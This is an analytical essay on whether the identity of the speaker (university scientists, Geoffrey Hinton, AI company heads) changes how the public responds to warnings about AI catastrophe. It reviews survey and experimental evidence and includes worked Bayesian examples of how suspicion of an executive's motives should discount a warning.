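Democrats and Republicans also perceive the risks of AI similarly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. This similarity makes experiments on AI warnings easier to interpret. A climate scientist's name might worry liberals and irritate conservatives, leaving the average response almost unchanged. An AI scientist's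 name is less likely to have such opposite effects, although that could have changed since Walter and colleagues collected their last data in February 2025.

### Whom Americans trust on AI safety

In autumn 2025 a polling firm asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The leading answers in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) were university AI researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives a combined figure of 69% for international bodies and the two groups of researchers, and reports that AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

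AI researchers did well in this survey and poorly in the one by Walter and colleagues, but the results are compatible because people can trust AI researchers less than other scientists and still prefer them to executives and journalists. Describing the researchers as "at universities" also helps, because it makes clear that they don't work for an AI company.

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI capabilities. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. Dual-process theories imply that people who know little rely most on the source of a message, but this group may respond in much the same way to a warning from a professor as to one from a company head. Among the 24% with the highest scores, about a quarter trusted nobody.

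The questionnaire itself contained an expert cue. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read that "many AI researchers" believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The cue may still have raised that number, but its effect can't be measured because everyone read the same description.

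The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults, conducted in May 2026, that asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI. It found that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", while 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34% did not trust them at all. The poll also asked whose judgement on AI regulation people trusted more. Adults as a whole preferred their member of Congress to an AI company's chief executive by 34% to 26%, with the rest unsure. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% their member of Congress.

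Trusting someone to make decisions is different from believing what they say. A person might want Sam Altman to have no say over AI policy and still take his warnings seriously. Distrust evidently doesn't stop people from agreeing with AI leaders that the technology could destroy humanity. Most Americans did agree in a September Politico poll, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

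### What distrust does to a warning

People can distrust AI scientists for opposite reasons, and the reason affects how they take a warning. Suppose three readers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before an AI scientist warns of one. Ann thinks AI scientists exaggerate to attract money, so she puts the chance that this scientist would give the warning at 90% if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. Ben thinks AI scientists play down the dangers of their own work, so he puts these chances at 30% and 3%. Cora trusts AI scientists and puts the chances at 80% and 10%.

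By Bayes' rule, each reader should multiply the odds of catastrophe, which start at 1 to 9, by the first figure divided by the second:

| Reader | Opinion of AI scientists | Odds multiplied by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | They exaggerate | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ben | They play down danger | 10 | 53% |
| Cora | They are honest | 8 | 47% |

Ann and Ben might both rate AI scientists 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness but react differently to the scientists' warning about AI risk. Ann barely changes her view. Ben hears the warning as an admission, so he changes his view more than Cora, who trusts the scientists.

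Two surveys give some evidence that distrust and worry about AI can go together. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on its safety, compared with 20% overall. Eom and colleagues found that 53% of people with little regard for science as an authority considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those with high regard for it. Neither survey shows that anyone reasons like Ben, and people who worry about AI may simply distrust those who build it.

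In experiments on other subjects, the same fact about a scientist has raised credibility with some readers and lowered it with others. In *When research is me-search*, people rated how credible they expected the findings of a Dr. Lohr to be, and some learned that Lohr was personally affected by the topic. This raised Lohr's credibility among people with favourable attitudes to veganism (a standardised effect of 0.18) and lowered it among people with unfavourable ones (−0.32). On average it made no significant difference. An experiment on AI warnings could miss effects like these if it measured only how much people trusted AI scientists. Researchers would also need to ask participants, before showing them the message, whether they expected AI scientists to exaggerate the danger or hide it.

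## Experiments that keep the message and change its source

The surveys suggest that Americans trust university researchers on AI safety more than they trust company heads. That matters for warnings only if people respond differently to the same words depending on who says them. Experimenters can test this by randomly attributing one text to different sources. Few researchers have done this with messages about AI, and most of the texts they used concern less alarming topics than extinction, such as electricity use.

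### Quotations without names

It helps to know first how people respond to the words alone. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 people for Toscano and Stone (2026), *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. Respondents read statements about AI by five prominent people, in random order and without the speakers' names. These are the shares of American voters who agreed:

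| Speaker (not shown to respondents) | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser at the time | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
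| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's 28-point lead over Andreessen does not measure how much people trust either man, because respondents didn't know who was speaking. It may only mean that moral discernment is easier to agree with than a duty to build AI. Toscano and Stone removed the names so that opinions of the speakers would not affect reactions to the statements.

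Measuring the effect of the names would have required showing them to a random half of the respondents. If 33% of that half had agreed with Altman's statement, against 38% of the other half, his name would have lowered agreement by five points. With about 3,100 people in each half, the poll could have reliably detected a difference of roughly 3.5 points. This design would have compared responses to the same statement with and without the name, so the Pope's statement could have stayed at the top of the list even if his name had no effect or put some people off.

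Readers may guess who made a statement even when it carries no name. The Pope's statement asks for "a genuine reverence for life", which sounds more like a clergyman than an investor. Anyone who follows the AI debate might also recognise Andreessen.

Toscano and Stone ran one randomised experiment, in which they told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with a particular position on AI and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. This measures how a position affects support for the candidate who holds it, whereas a test of expert cues measures whether people support a position more or less depending on who endorses it.

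### A scientific study or a news article

The largest published experiment to randomise the source of a message about AI used messages about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans from the online panel Prolific. Some read the good news that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read the bad news that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

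Each text came in two versions. One cited a scientific study or an analysis by a scientist, and the other cited "a recent news article". The versions differed only in these few words and a link to the source. That made four groups of 427 to 431 people, plus a control group of 426 who read nothing.

Respondents then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the control group's average and how far each other group differed from it, adjusted for characteristics such as age and earlier use of AI.

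| Outcome | Control average | Good news, scientists | Good news, news article | Bad news, scientist | Bad news, news article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

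The message mattered far more than its source. On the environment question, good news raised the average by about 20 points and bad news lowered it by about 29. Changing the source shifted the average by only 0.3 points for the good news and 2.1 for the bad, and the scientists were not more persuasive in either case.

The question about humanity is the closest to AI risk in general. Bad news about electricity also lowered people's expectations on this question, by about 10 points, and again it hardly mattered whether the news came from a scientist.

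The regulation row does not clearly show that scientists are more persuasive than articles. Bad news from a scientist raised support for regulation by 7.6 points, which was significant, while the same news from an article raised it by 3.3, which was not. But the two effects need to be compared directly, and the 4.3-point gap between them has a standard error of about 3.2 with groups of this size, so it could easily be due to chance.

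Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between sources on only one of 14 questions. Good news from scientists increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more than good news from an article (p = 0.036). With two kinds of news per question, there were 28 comparisons between sources, and one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level even if the source never mattered.

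This result is surprising because respondents trusted scientists more than news media. Before reading anything, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. One would expect a 27-point gap to affect at least some of the responses.

The two versions may have been too similar. Readers would not expect a reporter to have measured Google's electricity use, so those who read that an article gave the figure probably assumed that it came from a researcher. In that case, both groups credited a scientist. The source was also only a few words in a paragraph full of figures, and some people may have skipped over it. Others evidently noticed it, because when Brodeur and colleagues asked at the end what the study had been about, people who had read the news versions were more likely to pick "media bias" than those who had read the scientists'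 versions.

Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out if people who trust scientists changed their views more and people who distrust them changed theirs less. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check this but left it for later work.

The experiment has two other limits. First, the standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 7 points on each difference between sources, so the experiment can rule out an advantage for the scientist as large as the effect of the content, but not one of four or five points. Second, no group read the text without a source, so citing a scientist and citing an article may both have made the text more persuasive by about the same amount, and the experiment could not have detected it.

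Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment with a similar result. Hafner, Elmes and Read tested four kinds of messenger on households choosing a heating system. The messenger also made no difference there, while the content had a substantial effect.

### A label that people believed

Unlike the study by Brodeur and colleagues, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) included an unattributed version. Some of its messages were attributed to AI, though none were about AI. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed or passed rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the researchers wanted to know whether such labels would make the content less persuasive.

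In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies: research on engineering the climate, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all four messages. A third of the participants read that the author was an expert AI model, a third read that it was a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

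The messages worked, moving support by 9.74 points on average, but the labels made little difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert minus human expert | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI expert minus no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

Neither difference was significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message, how confident they were in their opinion, or whether they would share the message.

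For expert cues, the most relevant comparison is between the human expert label and no label. Based on the two figures in the table, naming a policy expert added about 1.2 points, or roughly an eighth of the message's own effect. This difference too could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as high as 3 points. Reliably detecting an effect of 1.2 points would take about 2,800 people per label, and Gallegos and colleagues had about 530.

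Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed that a person had. Disbelief therefore can't account for much of the result. If the human label's effect had been three points higher than the AI label's among people who believed the label they saw, and every doubter had responded as if they had seen the other label, the measured gap would still have been about 2.5 points.

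People can believe a label about who wrote a message without being any more or less persuaded by the message. The simplest explanation is that they judge the authorship and the argument separately. Someone can accept that a policy expert wrote the case for paying college athletes and still decide based on the reasons given, as they would have without the label. Petty and colleagues found something similar, in that the source no longer made a significant difference when students expected to sit the exam themselves. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, factual writing of the kind language models produce may be credible whoever the author is.

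The expert cues also differed less between groups than it might seem. Both labels described an expert, so people may have found the two authors about equally qualified. The researchers had also prompted GPT-4o to make the messages persuasive with evidence and "expert endorsement", so people in the unlabelled group read expert cues too, and a label could only add another expert to those already in the text.

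When asked who wrote the message, 39% of the readers who saw no label thought a human had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The human label raised the share who thought a human wrote it by 50 percentage points, to 89%. So if believing in a human author raised support by two points, adding the label would have raised it by only about one.

Older people, however, were less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one, by 3.1 points. This result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044), and age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues tried. When they excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the overall gap between the human and AI labels also grew, from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and came close to significance. But people who doubted the label may differ in other ways from those who believed it, so excluding them means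 the two label groups are no longer strictly random.

Other work on AI authorship suggests that labels can change how people rate a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes experiments by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-written marketing and advocacy texts above human-written ones when they didn't know the source. When they were told the source, they rated the same text more favourably if they believed a person had written it. The review concludes that credibility can aid persuasion, but that a high rating doesn't prove anyone was persuaded.

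Even effects on ratings are inconsistent. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found 28 that reported whether an AI byline changed the perceived credibility of news. Most of those 28 found no effect, or one that depended on factors such as the topic.

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. Kumkale and colleagues found that a credible source has its largest advantage under those conditions, so labels should have mattered most here. The small effect is therefore stronger evidence that the labels tested matter little, although a label reading "written by a lobbyist" might well have made more difference.

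Warnings about AI catastrophe may leave more room for the source, since they are harder to judge than the case for paying college athletes.

### Critical posts about AI on Weibo

Two Chinese experiments used mock posts from Weibo, a social media platform, and measured fear or anxiety about AI, so they test more directly whether an expert's name makes people more worried. The first is small and didn't keep the message exactly the same.

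In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Expertise and emotion*, 102 participants, nearly all university students, read negative posts about AI in May 2024. The researchers attributed the posts to 12 influencers, whose profiles they had adapted from real accounts. Raters had judged six of the profiles expert and six inexpert. Each influencer had one calm post and one emotional one, and every participant saw all four combinations of expertise and tone.

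Criticism from experts left people with a slightly better opinion of AI than criticism from non-experts. They rated AI's usefulness at 4.77 out of 7 after reading experts' posts and 4.58 after reading non-experts' posts. Liu and colleagues think this happened because people distrust experts and react against their message.

A more mundane explanation is that the experts' profiles reminded readers that AI is useful, whatever the post said. Besides scientists, the experts included executives of leading AI companies and people who regularly recommended AI products. In any case, someone can find AI useful and still fear it.

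Anxiety is the more relevant measure, and Liu and colleagues' items for it included whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal. Emotional posts made people more anxious than calm ones, by 0.7 points when the posts were attributed to non-experts and 1.0 points when they were attributed to experts. The gap was larger for experts because their calm posts caused less anxiety than non-experts' calm posts, while their emotional posts caused about as much, so attributing a post to an expert didn't make it more worrying in either tone.

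This evidence is weak because each author apparently had their own two messages, so the experts and non-experts said different things. With six authors of each kind, a few unusually alarming posts could affect the comparison. The anxiety analysis also treated about 2,400 answers from 102 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The second Chinese experiment suits this purpose better, but only its design and raw data are public. In April 2026, 635 adults from the online panel Wenjuanxing each saw one mock Weibo post for 40 seconds and could not skip it (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk of AI and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, or science influencers. The two kinds of risk and six sources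 make 12 groups of about 53 people each.

Afterwards participants rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI. Zhang also measured their trust in AI and in science, both before and after the post. The separate ratings of credibility and fear should show whether a source that people believe more also frightens them more, which is the step that Gallegos and colleagues found so weak. Including AI companies is valuable too, since they have an obvious reason not to advertise the risks of their own products.

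How large would a difference between sources have to be for this experiment to detect it? Each source has about 106 participants if the two kinds of risk are combined. By the rule of thumb given earlier, these comparisons are possible:

| Comparison | Smallest difference it can reliably detect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Scientists with the other five sources combined | 0.30 |
| One source with another | 0.38 |
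| One source with another, corrected for testing all 15 pairs | 0.52 |
| One source with another, for one kind of risk only | 0.54 |
| Whether the gap between two sources depends on the kind of risk | 0.77 |

If fear of AI varies about as much as anxiety did among the students Liu and colleagues studied, 0.38 standard deviations is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a large effect for a few words of attribution. Kumkale and colleagues' estimate for people who have an attitude but little knowledge is slightly smaller, at 0.33. The experiment would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a real difference of that size between two sources.

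Brodeur and colleagues calculated for their own study that an experiment needs 394 people per source to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Six sources would need about 2,400 people, nearly four times as many as Zhang had. Zhang's measure of trust in AI is probably more precise than the measure of fear, because Zhang can compare each person's answer about trust with the one they gave beforehand.

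If Zhang's analysis shows no significant difference between scientists and companies, that will not establish that Chinese readers treat them alike. A significant difference would be more informative, but it would not show whether the scientists had raised fear or the companies had lowered it, because no post appeared without a source. The ranking of the sources also might not hold in other countries, where people may have quite different opinions of their government and of traditional media.

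### Who speaks about regulation

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a pre-registered American experiment on support for regulation, conducted in a representative survey. The experiment, which also has no published results, randomised both what a media message said about AI and who delivered it. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job losses to automation, and the social effects of language models.

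Experiments that vary content and source independently can test whether a source helps some messages more than others. For example, an economist's name might make a warning about jobs more persuasive but do nothing for one about racial bias. An experiment that paired each topic only with its most natural spokesperson couldn't separate the effect of the topic from that of the spokesperson.

Mitts and Raviv also wanted to know whether the AI debate might become politicised. The average effect could be misleading on this question, because a senator's name might raise support for regulation in one party and lower it in the other.

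None of their three topics is human extinction, so a result would show whether sources affect support for AI rules in general. The effect could differ for catastrophe, because readers have no everyday experience of it to weigh against the speaker's opinion.

### No test yet of Hinton's name

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether the same warning about AI catastrophe was attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or any Nobel laureate. Hinton's prediction that the Nobel Prize would make people take him more seriously therefore remains untested.

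*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Participants answered a survey before and after reading one of five packets. Four packets described one of two types of AI system, in either human-like or neutral language. The fifth, called "Doomsday", bundled the experiment's warnings about AI into a set of articles about severe, large-scale risks to society.

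The Doomsday packet was a sensible check on whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. But it came in only one version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a warning's source from the effect of its content.

The experiments with unnamed sources are an uncertain guide to the effect of Hinton's name, and there are two reasons to expect a larger effect from it. In the environmental experiment, the scientist vouched for an electricity figure that readers could suppose somebody had measured, whereas Hinton is vouching for a judgement about machines that don't exist yet, and his standing is a large part of the reason to accept it. Some readers also know him by reputation.

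People who know Geoffrey Hinton's name may already have taken his warning into account, and for everyone else any effect has to come from the description that follows the name. An experimenter who wrote "Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate" would need another version with the name but not the prize to separate their effects.

Gallegos and colleagues told a third of their participants that a policy expert had written GPT-4o's text, and corrected this at the end. Attributing invented words to a real scientist is harder to justify, and two scientists seldom say exactly the same thing. The extinction statement avoids both problems because Hinton, Bengio and Altman all signed the same sentence. An experimenter could truthfully tell one group that Hinton signed it, tell another that Altman signed it, and show it to a third without naming a signatory. About 1,570 people per group would be enough to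 reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

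## Warnings from the heads of AI companies

Hinton and Altman both signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Hinton had just left Google, while Altman was running OpenAI. Altman therefore had a vested interest, though people disagree about whether it gave him a reason to keep quiet about the risk or to exaggerate it. If talk of extinction drives customers away, his warning should be more believable because he spoke against his own interest. If it attracts investors, or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't meet, his warning should count for less.

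### A criminal in favour of stricter courts

Speakers seem to persuade people more easily when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Aronson later wrote in his textbook *The Social Animal* that the criminal's argument for weaker courts had moved readers slightly toward the opposite view.

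In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran an experiment that separated two reasons for discounting what a speaker says. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could make major changes to its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk polluting the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously been affiliated with environmental interests, others with industrial ones. Participants were also told that the audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

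The speech was less persuasive when the lawyer's background or audience made it predictable. Participants thought the lawyer with environmental ties was sincere but saw the issue one-sidedly (a "knowledge bias"). They thought the lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere (a "reporting bias").

The head of an AI company could have both biases. They may sincerely overrate AI's power after a decade among people who expect it to transform the world, and they may say whatever investors like to hear when raising money. Showing that Amodei means what he says would therefore rule out only the second bias.

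Wood lists nine studies, including the one with the criminal, in which people who argued against expectation generally seemed more honest and were more persuasive. But most of these studies compare a predictable speaker with a surprising one, so they don't show whether a predictable speaker does worse than one the audience knows nothing about. A 1968 study by Koeske and Crano included a speaker about whom participants had no expectations. Predictable speakers were slightly less credible than this speaker but equally persuasive. This is only one old study, but it suggests that attaching an executive's name to a warning might make people more suspicious without making the warning less effective.

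Participants in these experiments could easily tell what the speaker's interest was, since criminals presumably prefer weak courts. When the speaker heads an AI company, people disagree about what that interest is.

### Warnings that frighten customers

Executives usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, although he thinks the AI companies' warnings are a ploy. Most heads of large technology companies have also played down the dangers of AI. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (late 2024) collects their statements and lists Musk as the only current head of a Big Tech firm to have explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a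 meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he feared lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

By 2026 AI companies had reason to think that frightening the public was harming them. In an NBC News poll that spring, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that several chief executives privately said they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. In April, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then asked people in the industry to moderate their language, saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily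 responsible".

Lehane would have had little reason to discourage alarm if OpenAI's leadership had thought it was good for business. But he was also talking about predictions of mass unemployment, which probably frighten more customers than warnings of extinction do. The poll doesn't show that warnings made AI unpopular, since people were also worried about their electricity bills and their children's schooling.

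Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the most detailed case that the warnings are not a commercial ploy. He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, so the companies' interests can't explain the concern. He also argues that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Obsolete notes that Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI.

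This is good evidence that the fear came before the business, but weaker evidence about why an executive repeats it in a given month, because someone can believe something for years and mention it more when doing so is profitable. Altman's record fits several explanations. In late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and he didn't mention extinction in a 2024 essay. Obsolete attributes this softening to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which would mean that warnings were bad for business. In September 2026 Altman was warning again, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. That could be because selling shares had made warnings profitable, or because the technology had become more dangerous.

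Employees who resign give stronger evidence that they are sincere, because others can see what they give up. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030 and that this was "not a marketing stunt". A company head who gives a warning but stays in the job makes no comparable sacrifice. OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving a speech, but people who suspect the company's motives have only its word for why it did so.

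### Warnings that sell

Altman himself supplied the best-known phrase for the opposite view. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that it considered too capable at hacking for wider release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, but OpenAI soon released a security tool and restricted access to that too. Altman was not a neutral judge of a rival's motives, but people who already distrusted the industry could now cite one of its leaders.

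Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public at around a trillion dollars, and that investors paying such prices want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

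Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a July commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI that hinted at human extinction. Anthropic would presumably have left that idea out if it thought it could only hurt sales.

Axios suggests that both readings could be right, because warnings alarm consumers but can appeal to investors and large business customers by implying that only a few companies can build such a technology safely. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Readers may therefore see a warning as an admission if they think of the company's customers, or as an advertisement if they think of its shareholders.

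Investors, however, don't seem to need the warnings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. In the two years after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Nvidia differs somewhat from the companies that build AI models, because it sells chips to everyone and doesn't have to persuade anyone that its own model is the most powerful. But its case shows that a company can profit enormously from AI while its chief executive dismisses the danger.

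### Warnings that bring rules, or delay them

Some people suspect instead that companies want regulation that they can afford and their competitors can't. Alexander calls this the most popular theory of all, but rejects it. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei both said that the leading models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

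The companies' record on legislation only partly supports the theory that they want rules to protect them from competition. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Companies seeking such protection might have welcomed the bill, though they could also have been waiting for a law that suited them better.

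Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings were meant to avoid regulation. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. None of these executives observed the moratorium. Kayser-Bril writes that official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and, moments later, praising the industry's voluntary rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected to the 2026 warnings on similar grounds, telling the Associated Press that military AI systems are "already used to kill people".

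The sequence of events fits this account, but politicians may instead have listened because they had just seen from ChatGPT what AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction distract the public from immediate harms. Their experiments don't rule out an effect on legislators, who have less time and whom companies lobby directly.

Suspicion of the warnings now comes from both the left and the right. According to Obsolete, critics on the left made it popular, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later adopted versions of it. In March 2026 David Sacks complained that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", and by September he had dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Donald Trump called talk of a risk to humanity a hoax designed to help China. A respondent in an experiment may therefore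 have heard Altman's warnings described as a sales pitch, an attempt to get favourable laws, a distraction from discrimination or a way of helping a foreign rival.

### How much suspicion should take away

These suspicions give a listener reason to discount a warning, but seldom reason to become less worried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and believes that company heads would be 60% likely to warn if the danger were real and 40% likely if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, they would warn in 60 of the 100 where the danger is real and in 360 of the 900 where it isn't. Since 60 of the 420 warnings are correct, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

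Now suppose the listener hears from a scientist with nothing to gain, who would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The scientist warns 60 times when there is danger and 90 times when there isn't, so the listener's estimate rises to 40%. The table adds three other opinions a listener might hold, also with invented numbers.

| What the listener believes about the speaker | Chance of a warning if danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
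|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested scientist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Company head who loses customers by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Company head who gains something by warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Company head who warns whatever the facts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Company head who hides real dangers and hypes imaginary ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |

A company head can be as persuasive as the disinterested scientist if listeners expect the company head to stay quiet, just as Ben expected AI scientists to play down danger. Even complete cynicism, in the fourth row, only reduces the effect to zero.

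The warning would reassure people only if they believed that company heads are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Someone who had read that tobacco companies disputed the evidence against their product might believe this, reasoning that the makers of a deadly technology would hide the danger. But few of the critics quoted above make that argument, and Serazio explicitly allows that the risks may be real.

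A warning can also backfire for reasons that have little to do with the speaker's motives. People may dislike the speaker and want to disagree, or resent an obvious attempt to frighten them. They may also conclude that a campaigner who relies on Altman's opinion has no better argument. If an experiment found that naming a company head reduced worry, researchers would need to check for these reactions before attributing the result to suspicion of self-interest.

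Many listeners probably don't know which row of the table to believe. Suppose someone thinks company heads are equally likely to lose by warning (the second row) or to gain by it (the third). After a warning, that person's estimate should rise only to 18%, not to 27%, the midpoint between the two rows' estimates of 14% and 40%. Executives warn more often when they gain by it, so hearing a warning is a sign that they gain. With these numbers, the listener's confidence that company heads gain by warning should rise from 50% to 85%. Frequent warnings could therefore make company heads less credible even if each one is sincere.

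Real people evidently don't change their estimates this much. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need only about 15 people per group to detect the difference between 14% and 40%. Brodeur and colleagues had more than 400 per group and found almost no difference between scientists and news articles, though on a different subject. The example is a better guide to the direction in which suspicion should work than to the size of its effect. The AI-company posts in Zhang's Weibo experiment may give some indication of that size among Chinese readers.

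### What people think the motive is

No published poll seems to cover why people think the heads of AI companies warn about AI. Pollsters have asked about trust instead, as in YouGov's one-question survey from November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies* (2026). As with ratings of AI scientists, a low rating doesn't show whether people think the leaders are exaggerating the risks or concealing them.

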